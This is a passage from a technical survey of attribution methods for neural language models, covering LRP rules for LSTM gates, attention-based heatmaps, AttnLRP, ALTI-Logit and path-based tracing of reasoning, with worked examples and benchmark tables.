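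The test included gradient×input, occlusion and **contextual decomposition** as well as the four LRP rules. Contextual decomposition was designed for LSTMs. It splits every internal state into a part that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part that comes from everything else, using linear approximations of the network's nonlinear functions.

The table gives the average correlation between score and number, and the share of the total absolute score that fell on the two relevant positions, both in percent.

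| Method | Addition: first number | Second number | Share | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-takes-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient×input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
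| Half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Addition is easier than subtraction because order doesn't matter, so a network can simply total the first slots. For subtraction, it has to use its gates to store which number came first. Order often matters in language too, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things.

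According to Arras and colleagues, occlusion probably fails on subtraction because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers, and occluding one leaves a single relevant number. The set-up suggests another cause. Every position in the training data had a number in one of its two slots, so the networks had never been trained on a position with two zeros. Blanking out even an irrelevant position could therefore disturb the output, which would explain why three quarters of the total score went to positions that should have scored zero. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because its linear approximations become inaccurate when gates are almost fully open or closed.

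A method that fails these tasks on a network with one memory cell is hard to trust on a larger one. Passing is weaker evidence that a method is reliable, partly because both tasks have a linear answer, which suits gradient×input. The second 2019 study also reports that signal-takes-all gives worse results as the LSTM gains memory cells, perhaps because larger networks also store the numbers in their gates.

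In one case from that study, signal-takes-all missed an important input. An agent in a simple game collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a money bag. Arras and colleagues trained a modified LSTM, with an input gate but no forget or output gate, to predict the final reward. In the trained network, the money bag opened the input gate, which started the coin count. Signal-takes-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the bag. The proportional and half rules, which send relevance through gates, both assigned relevance to the bag. The best rule therefore depends on whether a network's gates only regulate information or also carry it.

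### Deleting words from film reviews

The next comparison used real text from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose film-review sentences have labels from "very negative" to "very positive". The classifier was an LSTM that processed each sentence in both directions. Its accuracy was modest even for its time, at 46.3% on the five classes and 82.9% on positive versus negative.

Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and rescaled the change in accuracy so that random removal scored 0% and removal guided by occlusion scored 100%. Occlusion scores a word by how much the true class's probability drops when the word is removed. This is nearly the same procedure as the test, which gives occlusion a built-in advantage, so it is more useful as a reference point than as a competing method.

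Removing the highest-scoring words from correctly classified sentences gave scores of 97% for signal-takes-all, 92% for contextual decomposition, 66% for gradient×input and 35% for squared gradients. The proportional rule scored 15%, and the absolute and half rules were no better than chance. Removing the lowest-scoring words from misclassified sentences gave 49% for signal-takes-all, 36% for contextual decomposition and 31% for gradient×input. Squared gradients scored −18% and were worse than chance, as they had been on newsgroup posts.

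Occlusion and contextual decomposition failed on subtraction but did well on film reviews. A few strong words determine the sentiment of most reviews, so a method can find them without handling word order correctly. Signal-takes-all was the only rule close to the top in both tests, and it is much faster than occlusion.

### What happens to "not good"

To see how the LSTM handled negation, Arras and colleagues paired the negators "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor" with 50 words that the LSTM rated as clearly positive. "Not good" stands for any of these phrases. They averaged the signal-takes-all scores over only the phrases that the LSTM assigned to the expected class.

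| Phrase | Target class | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| not good | Negative | not 2.5, good −1.4 |
| very good | Very positive | very 1.1, good 4.5 |
| not very good | Negative | not 2.74, very −0.34, good −2.00 |

The negator supports "negative" and the positive word opposes it, which makes sense. Whether a negator supports or opposes a class also depends on what follows it. In the 2017 heatmaps for "very negative", "n't" opposed the class when it came before "waste" and supported it before "funny".

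When Arras and colleagues instead negated negative words, the LSTM didn't handle the negation correctly. It rated 81% of the pairs negative, 18% very negative and only 1% neutral. It also misclassified the very positive sentence "it never fails to engage us". The heatmap shows "fails" as strong evidence and "never" as having almost no effect, although "never" did have an effect in "never engages us".

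These heatmaps are helpful but, as with the example neuron, single scores can't show how words interact. Suppose a model's positive score is 3 for "good", 0 for "not", 0 for an empty text and −2 for "not good". The Shapley values for "not good" are then 0.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "not". A cruder model that adds 0.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "not" in every context would produce the same heatmap. Only the first model has learned that "not" reverses "good", and a reader can't tell from the heatmap which model produced it.

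Occlusion gives a different result for the first model. Removing "good" raises the score from −2 to 0, so "good" gets −2 and appears as evidence against a positive review. This is correct by the definition of occlusion but likely to confuse anyone who reads the colour as the word's own sentiment.

A separate score for the interaction between the two words would distinguish the two models. It is the score of the pair, minus the scores of the two words alone, plus the score of the empty text. This gives −2 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −5 for one model and zero for the cruder one.

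*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced contextual decomposition, an early attempt to score phrases and interactions as well as single words. It found phrases within a review whose sentiment differed from the rest. The method's scores are approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) explains that the method counts any interaction between the chosen words and the others as part of the others' contribution, which is one source of error. The poor result on subtraction is another reason for caution.

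Phrase scores are also harder to display. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and 210 unbroken phrases, which is too many to colour at once, so someone has to choose which to show.

A controlled comparison often answers a specific question about negation more clearly than any heatmap. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in a word such as "not" and compared the model's scores for the two candidate answers. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) looked inside language models for features, or patterns of activity, that respond to negation. The feature it selected was active mainly on the negating word in Gemma-3-4B, mainly on the negated word in Llama-3.1-8B, and on both in Qwen3.5-9B. These are activations rather than attributions, but they are a reason not to expect every model's heatmap to highlight "not".

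### What newer recurrent models inherited

Recurrence returned in the 2020s with state-space models such as Mamba, which process long texts in time proportional to their length. Mamba updates a hidden state h from each input x:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

A, B and C depend on the input and determine what the model keeps, much like an LSTM's gates. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) treats them as constants when passing relevance back, which amounts to signal-takes-all. This was the most important part of the method. Without it, the score in a deletion test on film reviews fell from 1.978 to 0.577.

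Each Mamba block then multiplies the result by another gate. The half rule did better here, scoring 1.978 against 1.577 when the gate received nothing. This reverses the 2019 ranking, but the gates are different. An LSTM gate stays between 0 and 1, while this one has no upper limit and can go slightly negative, so it may well carry content of its own. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the half rule only for this gate, whereas the 2019 comparison applied it to every LSTM gate.

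*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still sums over the embedding to get one signed score per token, but it splits the score for a product between its factors by comparing two runs of the model, one with the original text and one with the tokens under study masked. Each factor receives its own change multiplied by the other factor's average over the two runs. Suppose masking moves the earlier gate from 0.9 to 0.5 and the signal from −0.6 to 0. The signal then receives −0.6 × 0.7 = −0.42 and the gate receives 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12, which add up to the full −0.54. For a single product, these are the Shapley values. A gate that doesn't change between the runs receives nothing, as under signal-takes-all. *DeltaTrace* applies this method to output gates in the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B, and uses a related averaging for the gates that control its memory.

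*MambaLIFT* (2026) draws three separate heatmaps for each layer of an image model built on Mamba's design. One shows relevance that passed through the input-dependent parameters, one shows relevance from content carried in the state, and one shows relevance from content that bypassed the state. The three add up exactly to the layer's total. In principle, this split could reveal the role of an input like the money bag, which only opens a gate.

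## How are tokens scored in a transformer?

Where an LSTM relies on its memory, a transformer connects tokens directly, through attention. It computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token j with the key of every token i, and a softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token j is the weighted average of the values:

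zⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d

aⱼᵢ = exp(zⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zⱼₖ)

oⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the length of the query vector. Each layer runs several of these units, called heads, in parallel and then processes each token separately in a small feed-forward network. Skip connections add each step's input to its output. Large models stack dozens of these layers.

### Attention weights as a heatmap

An attention weight only measures how much of a token's value vector goes into the head's output. The weights are easy to show as a heatmap because the model already computes one for each token and they add up to 1, but this heatmap leaves out the values. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of −5. The first contributes 0.09 and the second −0.5. The heatmap would highlight the first token and could not show that the second lowers the output.

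In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two tests of whether attention weights explain predictions. They worked mainly with LSTMs that had a single attention layer on top, not with transformers.

The first test compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. A simpler network that processed each word on its own reached about 0.65 on both datasets. A likely reason is that an LSTM's state at each position already contains information about other words, so the weight on a position doesn't measure the importance of that word alone.

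In the second test, Jain and Wallace looked for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the network put most weight on "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same output, 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that a heatmap of the original weights would mislead anyone who took "waste" to be responsible for the prediction.

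In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without training a model to produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to one number, so we should expect many weightings to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so an alternative explanation doesn't refute it.

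They then checked whether the networks needed attention. With equal weights for every word, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, so that dataset can't help settle the question. On diabetes diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most informative test passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that received each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. They also trained a second LSTM to make similar predictions with different attention weights. With those weights, the simple network scored only 0.503 on the diabetes task, although on an anaemia task it did as well as with the original LSTM's weights.

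This is good evidence that trained weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but weaker evidence about individual predictions, because a word can be useful for the task without having decided a particular prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments, and cites later work in which the answer depends heavily on the task.

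More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how a language model responds to instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. A reader could not tell from a heatmap of these weights whether the model had followed the instruction.

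### Attention rollout

A transformer adds a further difficulty, which is that a position in an upper layer holds a mixture of many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. Rollout averages the weights over the heads in each layer, allows for the skip connection by mixing in the identity matrix I, and multiplies the layers together:

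A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

Rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Suppose a text has two tokens and a model has two layers with identical attention weights. The first token's weights are 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on the second token, and the second token's weights are 0.2 on the first token and 0.8 on itself. Including the skip connection changes these to (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9). For the first token, rollout then gives a score of 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.52 to itself and 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.48 to the second token. The last layer's attention weights alone, 0.4 and 0.6, would have ranked the second token higher.

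Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and compared its token scores with occlusion scores on 2,000 sentences. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout had almost no advantage on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, which they tested on film reviews. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

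Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes that attention and the skip connection always contribute equally. Its scores are never negative, and they are the same whichever output the user wants to explain. In a model that generates text, tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the first tokens receive attention from all the later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour these first tokens unless the user corrects for this. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to regression models, describes the result as propagation through attention, not as the exact evolution of the model's internal states.

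*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) made the maps specific to a class by combining attention with gradients and LRP relevance. It also discarded negative contributions. Other researchers dropped attention maps and extended LRP instead.

### Passing relevance through attention

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers but used it only to rank attention heads, not to score input tokens. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) extended it to the tokens. They first worked out why gradient×input, which matches LRP's epsilon rule in simple ReLU networks, fails in transformers.

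One cause is LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector beforehand hardly changes the result. Gradient×input, summed over the vector, measures the effect of scaling that vector, so the sum is almost zero. If the vector's variance is 1 and the small constant in LayerNorm's denominator is 0.001, only 0.1% of the relevance passes through the layer. The other cause is attention. Changing a token also changes the attention weights, which adds a term to the sum and makes some heads count too much and others too little.

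Their method, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats LayerNorm's divisor and the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes a plain weighted sum, and the epsilon rule applies:

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ [ aⱼᵢvᵢ / Σₖ aⱼₖvₖ ] · R(oⱼ)

This is the same signal-takes-all rule used for LSTM gates, with the attention weight as the gate. It is easy to program because the user only has to set the software to ignore the constant parts when computing gradients, then run ordinary gradient×input.

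Suppose an attention head has two tokens whose values are single numbers, 2 and −1. Their comparison scores z are 1.39 and 0, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 1 = 1.4. If the relevance of the output is also 1.4, CP-LRP assigns a relevance of 1.6 to the first token and −0.2 to the second.

CP-LRP has a blind spot, though. If a token matters only because it steers a head's attention towards another token, it receives nothing from that head. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. In the example it works in three steps:

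1. It splits each product of weight and value equally. The values receive 0.8 and −0.1, and so do the weights.
2. It passes the weights' share through the softmax with the rule R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σₖ R(aₖ)). The shares add up to 0.7, so the first comparison score receives 1.39 · (0.8 − 0.8 · 0.7) = 0.33. The second receives 0 because its score is 0.
3. It splits the 0.33 equally between the first token's key and the query. The token that supplied the query now has a score too.

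Conservation fails in the second step, where 0.7 goes in and 0.33 comes out. The rest goes to a kind of hidden bias, because a softmax outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero.

### Splitting up the final score

For each possible next token, a language model computes a score, or logit, which a final softmax turns into a probability. ALTI-Logit, from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, starts from the way the model builds this number. Because of the skip connections, the last vector is simply the original embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. The logit of a token w is the product of this vector with a fixed vector U_w, so it splits into a sum:

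logit_w = x⁰ · U_w + Σ (attention outputs) · U_w + Σ (feed-forward outputs) · U_w

If the attention weights are held constant, each attention output splits further into one contribution per position. ALTI-Logit then traces the mixture at each position back to the input by multiplying matrices, as rollout does. Its matrices reflect the vectors that a block adds as well as the attention weights. In an example by Ferrando and colleagues, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The input token "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6.

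ALTI-Logit counts the feed-forward contributions towards the logit but doesn't trace them back to tokens, so the token scores add up to only part of the logit.

A single logit is often an awkward target because it combines several factors. In "The key to the cabinets is", the logit of "is" depends both on the need for a verb and on the need for a singular one. Yin and Neubig proposed contrastive explanations in 2022 to separate these factors. The target is the difference between two logits, here those of "is" and "are". Suppose "key" adds 3 to the logit of "is" and 1 to that of "are", while "to" adds 2 to both. In the contrastive heatmap, "key" scores 2 and "to" scores 0, so the map shows only what favoured the singular.

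Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, chooses between "has" and "have". ALTI-Logit highlighted the subject, "report". Gradients, gradient×input and leave-one-out did not highlight it and gave conflicting results. The target here is a choice between two single tokens, so an answer of many tokens needs a different target.

### Relevance for position

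Attention alone ignores word order, so a transformer must also be given each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that LRP should assign position its own relevance, which earlier versions of LRP for transformers did not do.

Some models, including GPT-2, add a learned position vector P to each token's embedding E. The epsilon rule can divide the relevance between them:

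R(P) = P / (P + E) · R(P + E)

If one entry of E is 3, the matching entry of P is 1, and their sum has relevance 8, then the word gets 6 and its position gets 2. A method that reports only the word's relevance leaves out a quarter of the total.

Llama and many other recent models use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Bakish and colleagues assign part of the queries' and keys' relevance to these rotations in every layer, then add up the positive scores for the word and for its position across all layers. Assigning relevance to the rotations requires a method like AttnLRP, because CP-LRP sends no relevance to queries and keys.

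A test on film reviews with Llama-2 7B measured how well the highest-scoring tokens reproduced the prediction. AttnLRP scored 0.779, and the proposed method scored 0.796. Position scores alone reached 0.771, nearly as high as AttnLRP. For next-token prediction with Llama-3 8B, the gain was only 0.003.

Part of the improvement may come from how the method combines the scores. Without the step that keeps each layer's positive position scores separate, the film-review result dropped to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. A second measure, based on the error in the output, still improved. Including position is sound in principle because word order carries meaning, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

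### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods on a grammatical task. Each model chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in about 29,000 real sentences, and the comparison used only the sentences that the model got right. The target to be explained was the logit of the predicted form minus the logit of the other. A parser identified the verb's subject, which served as the ground truth for the explanation.

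The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is an average over heatmaps. A heatmap gets 1 if the subject has the highest score, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third and so on. BERT fills in missing words, while the GPT-2 and Llama models predict the next one.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient×input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
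| BERT-large | – | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The best scoring method depends on the model. AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it ranks below both ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. The plain gradient is narrowly best on BERT-base but close to random on Llama. Gradient×input is no better than random on GPT-2 small.

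Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences, since the models have much the same components. One clue is that in their example heatmaps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the subject but also to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. If that token often ranks first, the subject can rank second at best, and leaving that token out might narrow the gap.

Even when the rank is good, much of the red in a heatmap can fall on words other than the subject. AttnLRP put only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject for Llama-3.2-1B, and no method did much better on any of the six models.

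Scores on benchmarks like this one also depend on how the examples are labeled. In a similar, earlier test by Ferrando and colleagues, ALTI-Logit scored only about 0.60 on GPT-2 small. According to Arras and colleagues, that test marked the first subject in the sentence as correct even when the verb belonged to another subject.

A more basic limitation is that nobody confirmed that the models used the subject to choose the verb. In "many people have", "many" also shows that the subject is plural, and a model could rely on that instead. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason. The benchmark therefore tests plausibility as well as faithfulness, though if a method ranks the subject no higher than chance, there must be another explanation for how the model got the verb right.

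### When brackets change the scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a weakness in AttnLRP's equal split with the function x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

A network can compute this as (x₁ · x₂) · x₃. The rule gives 12 to (x₁ · x₂) and 12 to x₃, then splits the first 12 equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x₁ · (x₂ · x₃) instead, the scores are (12, 6, 6). The function, its output and its gradients are the same, but x₁ and x₃ swap scores.

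Leave-one-out gives each of the three inputs a score of 24, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. But these scores add up to 72, three times the product. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 8 each, because each input is added last in a third of all orders, and only the last input raises the product from zero to 24.

The same thing happens in a trained network. You et al. built two image classifiers with identical weights and a simplified form of attention that has no softmax. One computed (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), which are mathematically equal. The AttnLRP scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores for both. An ordinary transformer applies softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping, so the experiment does not show how often the problem arises there.

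They used BERT as a realistic model and measured how closely each method agreed with leave-one-out. They also ran deletion tests, removing tokens from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up. The deletion score is the difference between the two results, and higher is better.

| Method | Short reviews (SST): correlation with leave-one-out | Short reviews: deletion score | Long reviews (IMDB): correlation with leave-one-out | Long reviews: deletion score |
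|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, because CP-LRP skips it and agrees better with leave-one-out. Switching the rule off in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the rule, which relies on the local slope, is inaccurate when several comparison scores are large but similar. The weights then look flat, although removing one token could change them greatly.

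This conclusion depends on leave-one-out being the right standard, and the deletion scores cast doubt on that. On long reviews, both LRP variants scored about twice as high as leave-one-out. Long reviews are often repetitive. If two words would each be enough to make a review positive, removing either one changes little, so leave-one-out scores both near zero. Masking tokens can also create unfamiliar inputs, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but deletion tests have the same problem, so they can't settle whether leave-one-out is the right standard.

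The bracketing example doesn't depend on leave-one-out. It extends the objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised against the original LRP with their two ReLU networks. One could reply that LRP explains how a network computes its function, not just the function itself. That defence is fair for a researcher studying the network's internals, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know which words a prediction depended on.

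### Newer implementations and tests

Until recently, AttnLRP required software with a modified copy of each supported model. Arras and colleagues showed that the gradient trick behind CP-LRP also works for AttnLRP. Their program computes half of each product normally and treats the other half as a constant. This leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, which produces the equal split. The program ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

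Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, defined rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. Software for computing gradients doesn't store all the numbers that LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a + b is 1 for both parts, so the software discards a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. Their program, DynamicLRP, waits to divide the relevance until it has recovered the values from earlier in the computation. Across 15 models for text, images and sound, it covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations without model-specific code.

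In two models that answer questions by marking a passage in a text, DynamicLRP gave its highest score to a token within the marked passage 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. These figures are less impressive than they look because the models produce their output at the start and end of the passage, which gives relevance a direct route back to those tokens.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method, LTP, on Llama-3.1-8B. LTP starts with the vector U_w for the target token and carries it backwards through the layers. In attention, half of the signal goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. An input token's score is the product of its embedding and the vector that reaches that token.

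To compare methods, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct answer. They then measured it again with those tokens kept and the rest replaced. The table shows the second probability minus the first, so higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
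| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient×input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Averaging the plain attention weights worked almost as well as LTP on reading comprehension, where a single phrase usually contains the answer. It fell far behind on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Rollout did worse than random on fact completion, which adds to the doubts about using it on models that generate text.

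LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, so it doesn't conserve the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the scores and the target was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient×input, so the scores are better read as a ranking than as shares of a total. The tests also used zero embeddings to represent missing words, which is a doubtful substitute. Jantsch and colleagues didn't include CP-LRP, AttnLRP or ALTI-Logit, so we don't know whether LTP improves on any of them.

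## How is a long generated answer traced back to its prompt?

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token is a separate prediction with its own heatmap. The explanation of the whole answer is a matrix with a row for each output token, containing a score for every earlier token. With a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the first row has 200 scores and the last has 499, because the input by then includes the first 299 tokens of the answer. The full matrix has 104,850 scores.

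Any method that explains a single prediction can fill a row, including occlusion, integrated gradients and the propagation rules for transformers. The usual target is the log-probability of the token that the model actually produced. These targets add up to the log-probability of the whole answer y given the prompt x:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Most users want one heatmap over the prompt, so many methods sum or average the rows. This can hide a strong effect on a few tokens. Suppose a 100-token answer contains one date, and a date in the prompt adds 5 to the log-probability of that token and nothing to the others, for an average score of 0.05. If the question mark at the end of the prompt adds 0.1 to every token, its average is twice as high, although the answer's only fact came from the date. Effects with opposite signs also cancel, so a word that adds 2 to one token's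 log-probability and subtracts 2 from another's scores zero.

Explaining only the date token solves both problems, unless the model worked the date out in several steps first.

### Influence that passes through the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer may depend on the prompt mainly through that reasoning. For example, a model might read a prompt with two tokens, p and q, then write a reasoning token r and a final answer. The shares in each row add up to 1.

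| Explained token | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer, direct row | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Answer, with r traced back | 0.91 | 0.09 | – |

The direct row gives the prompt only 0.1, all of it to p, so q appears irrelevant. Multiplying the shares along each path and adding up the paths gives p a score of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.91 and q a score of 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply this calculation to the whole matrix. Their method, CAGE, works with sentences to save computation:

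1. An existing attribution method scores every generated sentence against all earlier sentences, both in the prompt and in the answer.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum, which gives a matrix A.
3. It adds up the paths of every length: Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹.
4. The prompt columns of Y are the heatmap. For each explained sentence, they add up to 1.

The sum in the third step has finitely many terms because a sentence can only influence later ones, so no path can have more steps than the text has sentences.

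Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen 3 (4B and 8B) with three datasets. MorehopQA questions require combining several facts. In Facts, the model lists three of nine claims from the prompt. Math consists of school word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. For the main evaluation, they ran a deletion test on the prompt sentences and tracked the probability of the original output. One measure was the area under the probability curve, and a second also compared the sizes of the scores with the drops in probability.

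CAGE beat the plain sum of rows in all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA and Facts with the two 8B models, by 11% on average. It also won all 40 on Math, which used all four models, by an average of 16%. These are not 80 independent results, since the two measures come from the same deletions. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the method that fills the matrix, as the areas for Qwen 3 8B show (lower is better):

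| Method that fills the matrix | MorehopQA: rows → CAGE | Facts: rows → CAGE | Math: rows → CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sentences | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 |
| Replacing text with plausible alternatives (ReAGent) | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.202 → 0.149 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.223 → 0.218 |
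| Removing sentences, measuring the shift over the whole vocabulary | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 |

The first two methods improve by 21% to 26%, and the other three by less than 9%.

A second test on Math checked whether each original sentence of the problem received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. This test is weaker evidence because it assumes that all the original sentences matter about equally, and because the distractors were the words "Unrelated sentence.", which a model can easily ignore.

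### What multiplying shares assumes

CAGE treats a reasoning sentence as a uniform mixture of its sources. Suppose r is the phrase "12 pears", where p determined the number and q the fruit. If the final answer names only the fruit, the 0.9 attributed to r should all go to q. The fair scores are about 0.1 for p and 0.9 for q, almost the reverse of what CAGE reports. The matrix doesn't show this because it records how much the answer depended on r, but not which part of r it depended on.

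Normalising the rows also discards their scale. The scores for a sentence that the model would have written after almost any prompt still sum to one, just like those for a sentence that depends closely on the prompt. And because CAGE removes negative scores, the heatmap can't show evidence against the answer.

Walker and Ewetz argue that both steps are necessary for stability, and their own checks support this. On 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 14B, removing sentences gave an area of 0.179 with summed rows and 0.139 with CAGE (lower is better). Without the normalisation, CAGE lost its advantage, scoring 0.183. They describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation.

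Paths may also run through text that is uninformative to a reader. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examined how a suggestion in the prompt influenced the reasoning of several models. The tokens that most often received very high scores were mainly whitespace, punctuation and words repeated from the question. Grouping tokens into sentences makes the scores easier to read, but doesn't show that a sentence's meaning carried the influence.

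### Other ways to follow the reasoning

Path sums also work for models that take images as input. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula in a method called VTRACE, with an extra factor that can give longer paths less weight. In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap in a photograph divided into 176 patches. The cap ranked 164th by direct score and 51st when the calculation followed only the strongest path. It ranked second when all paths were included, because its influence had passed along many weak paths through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

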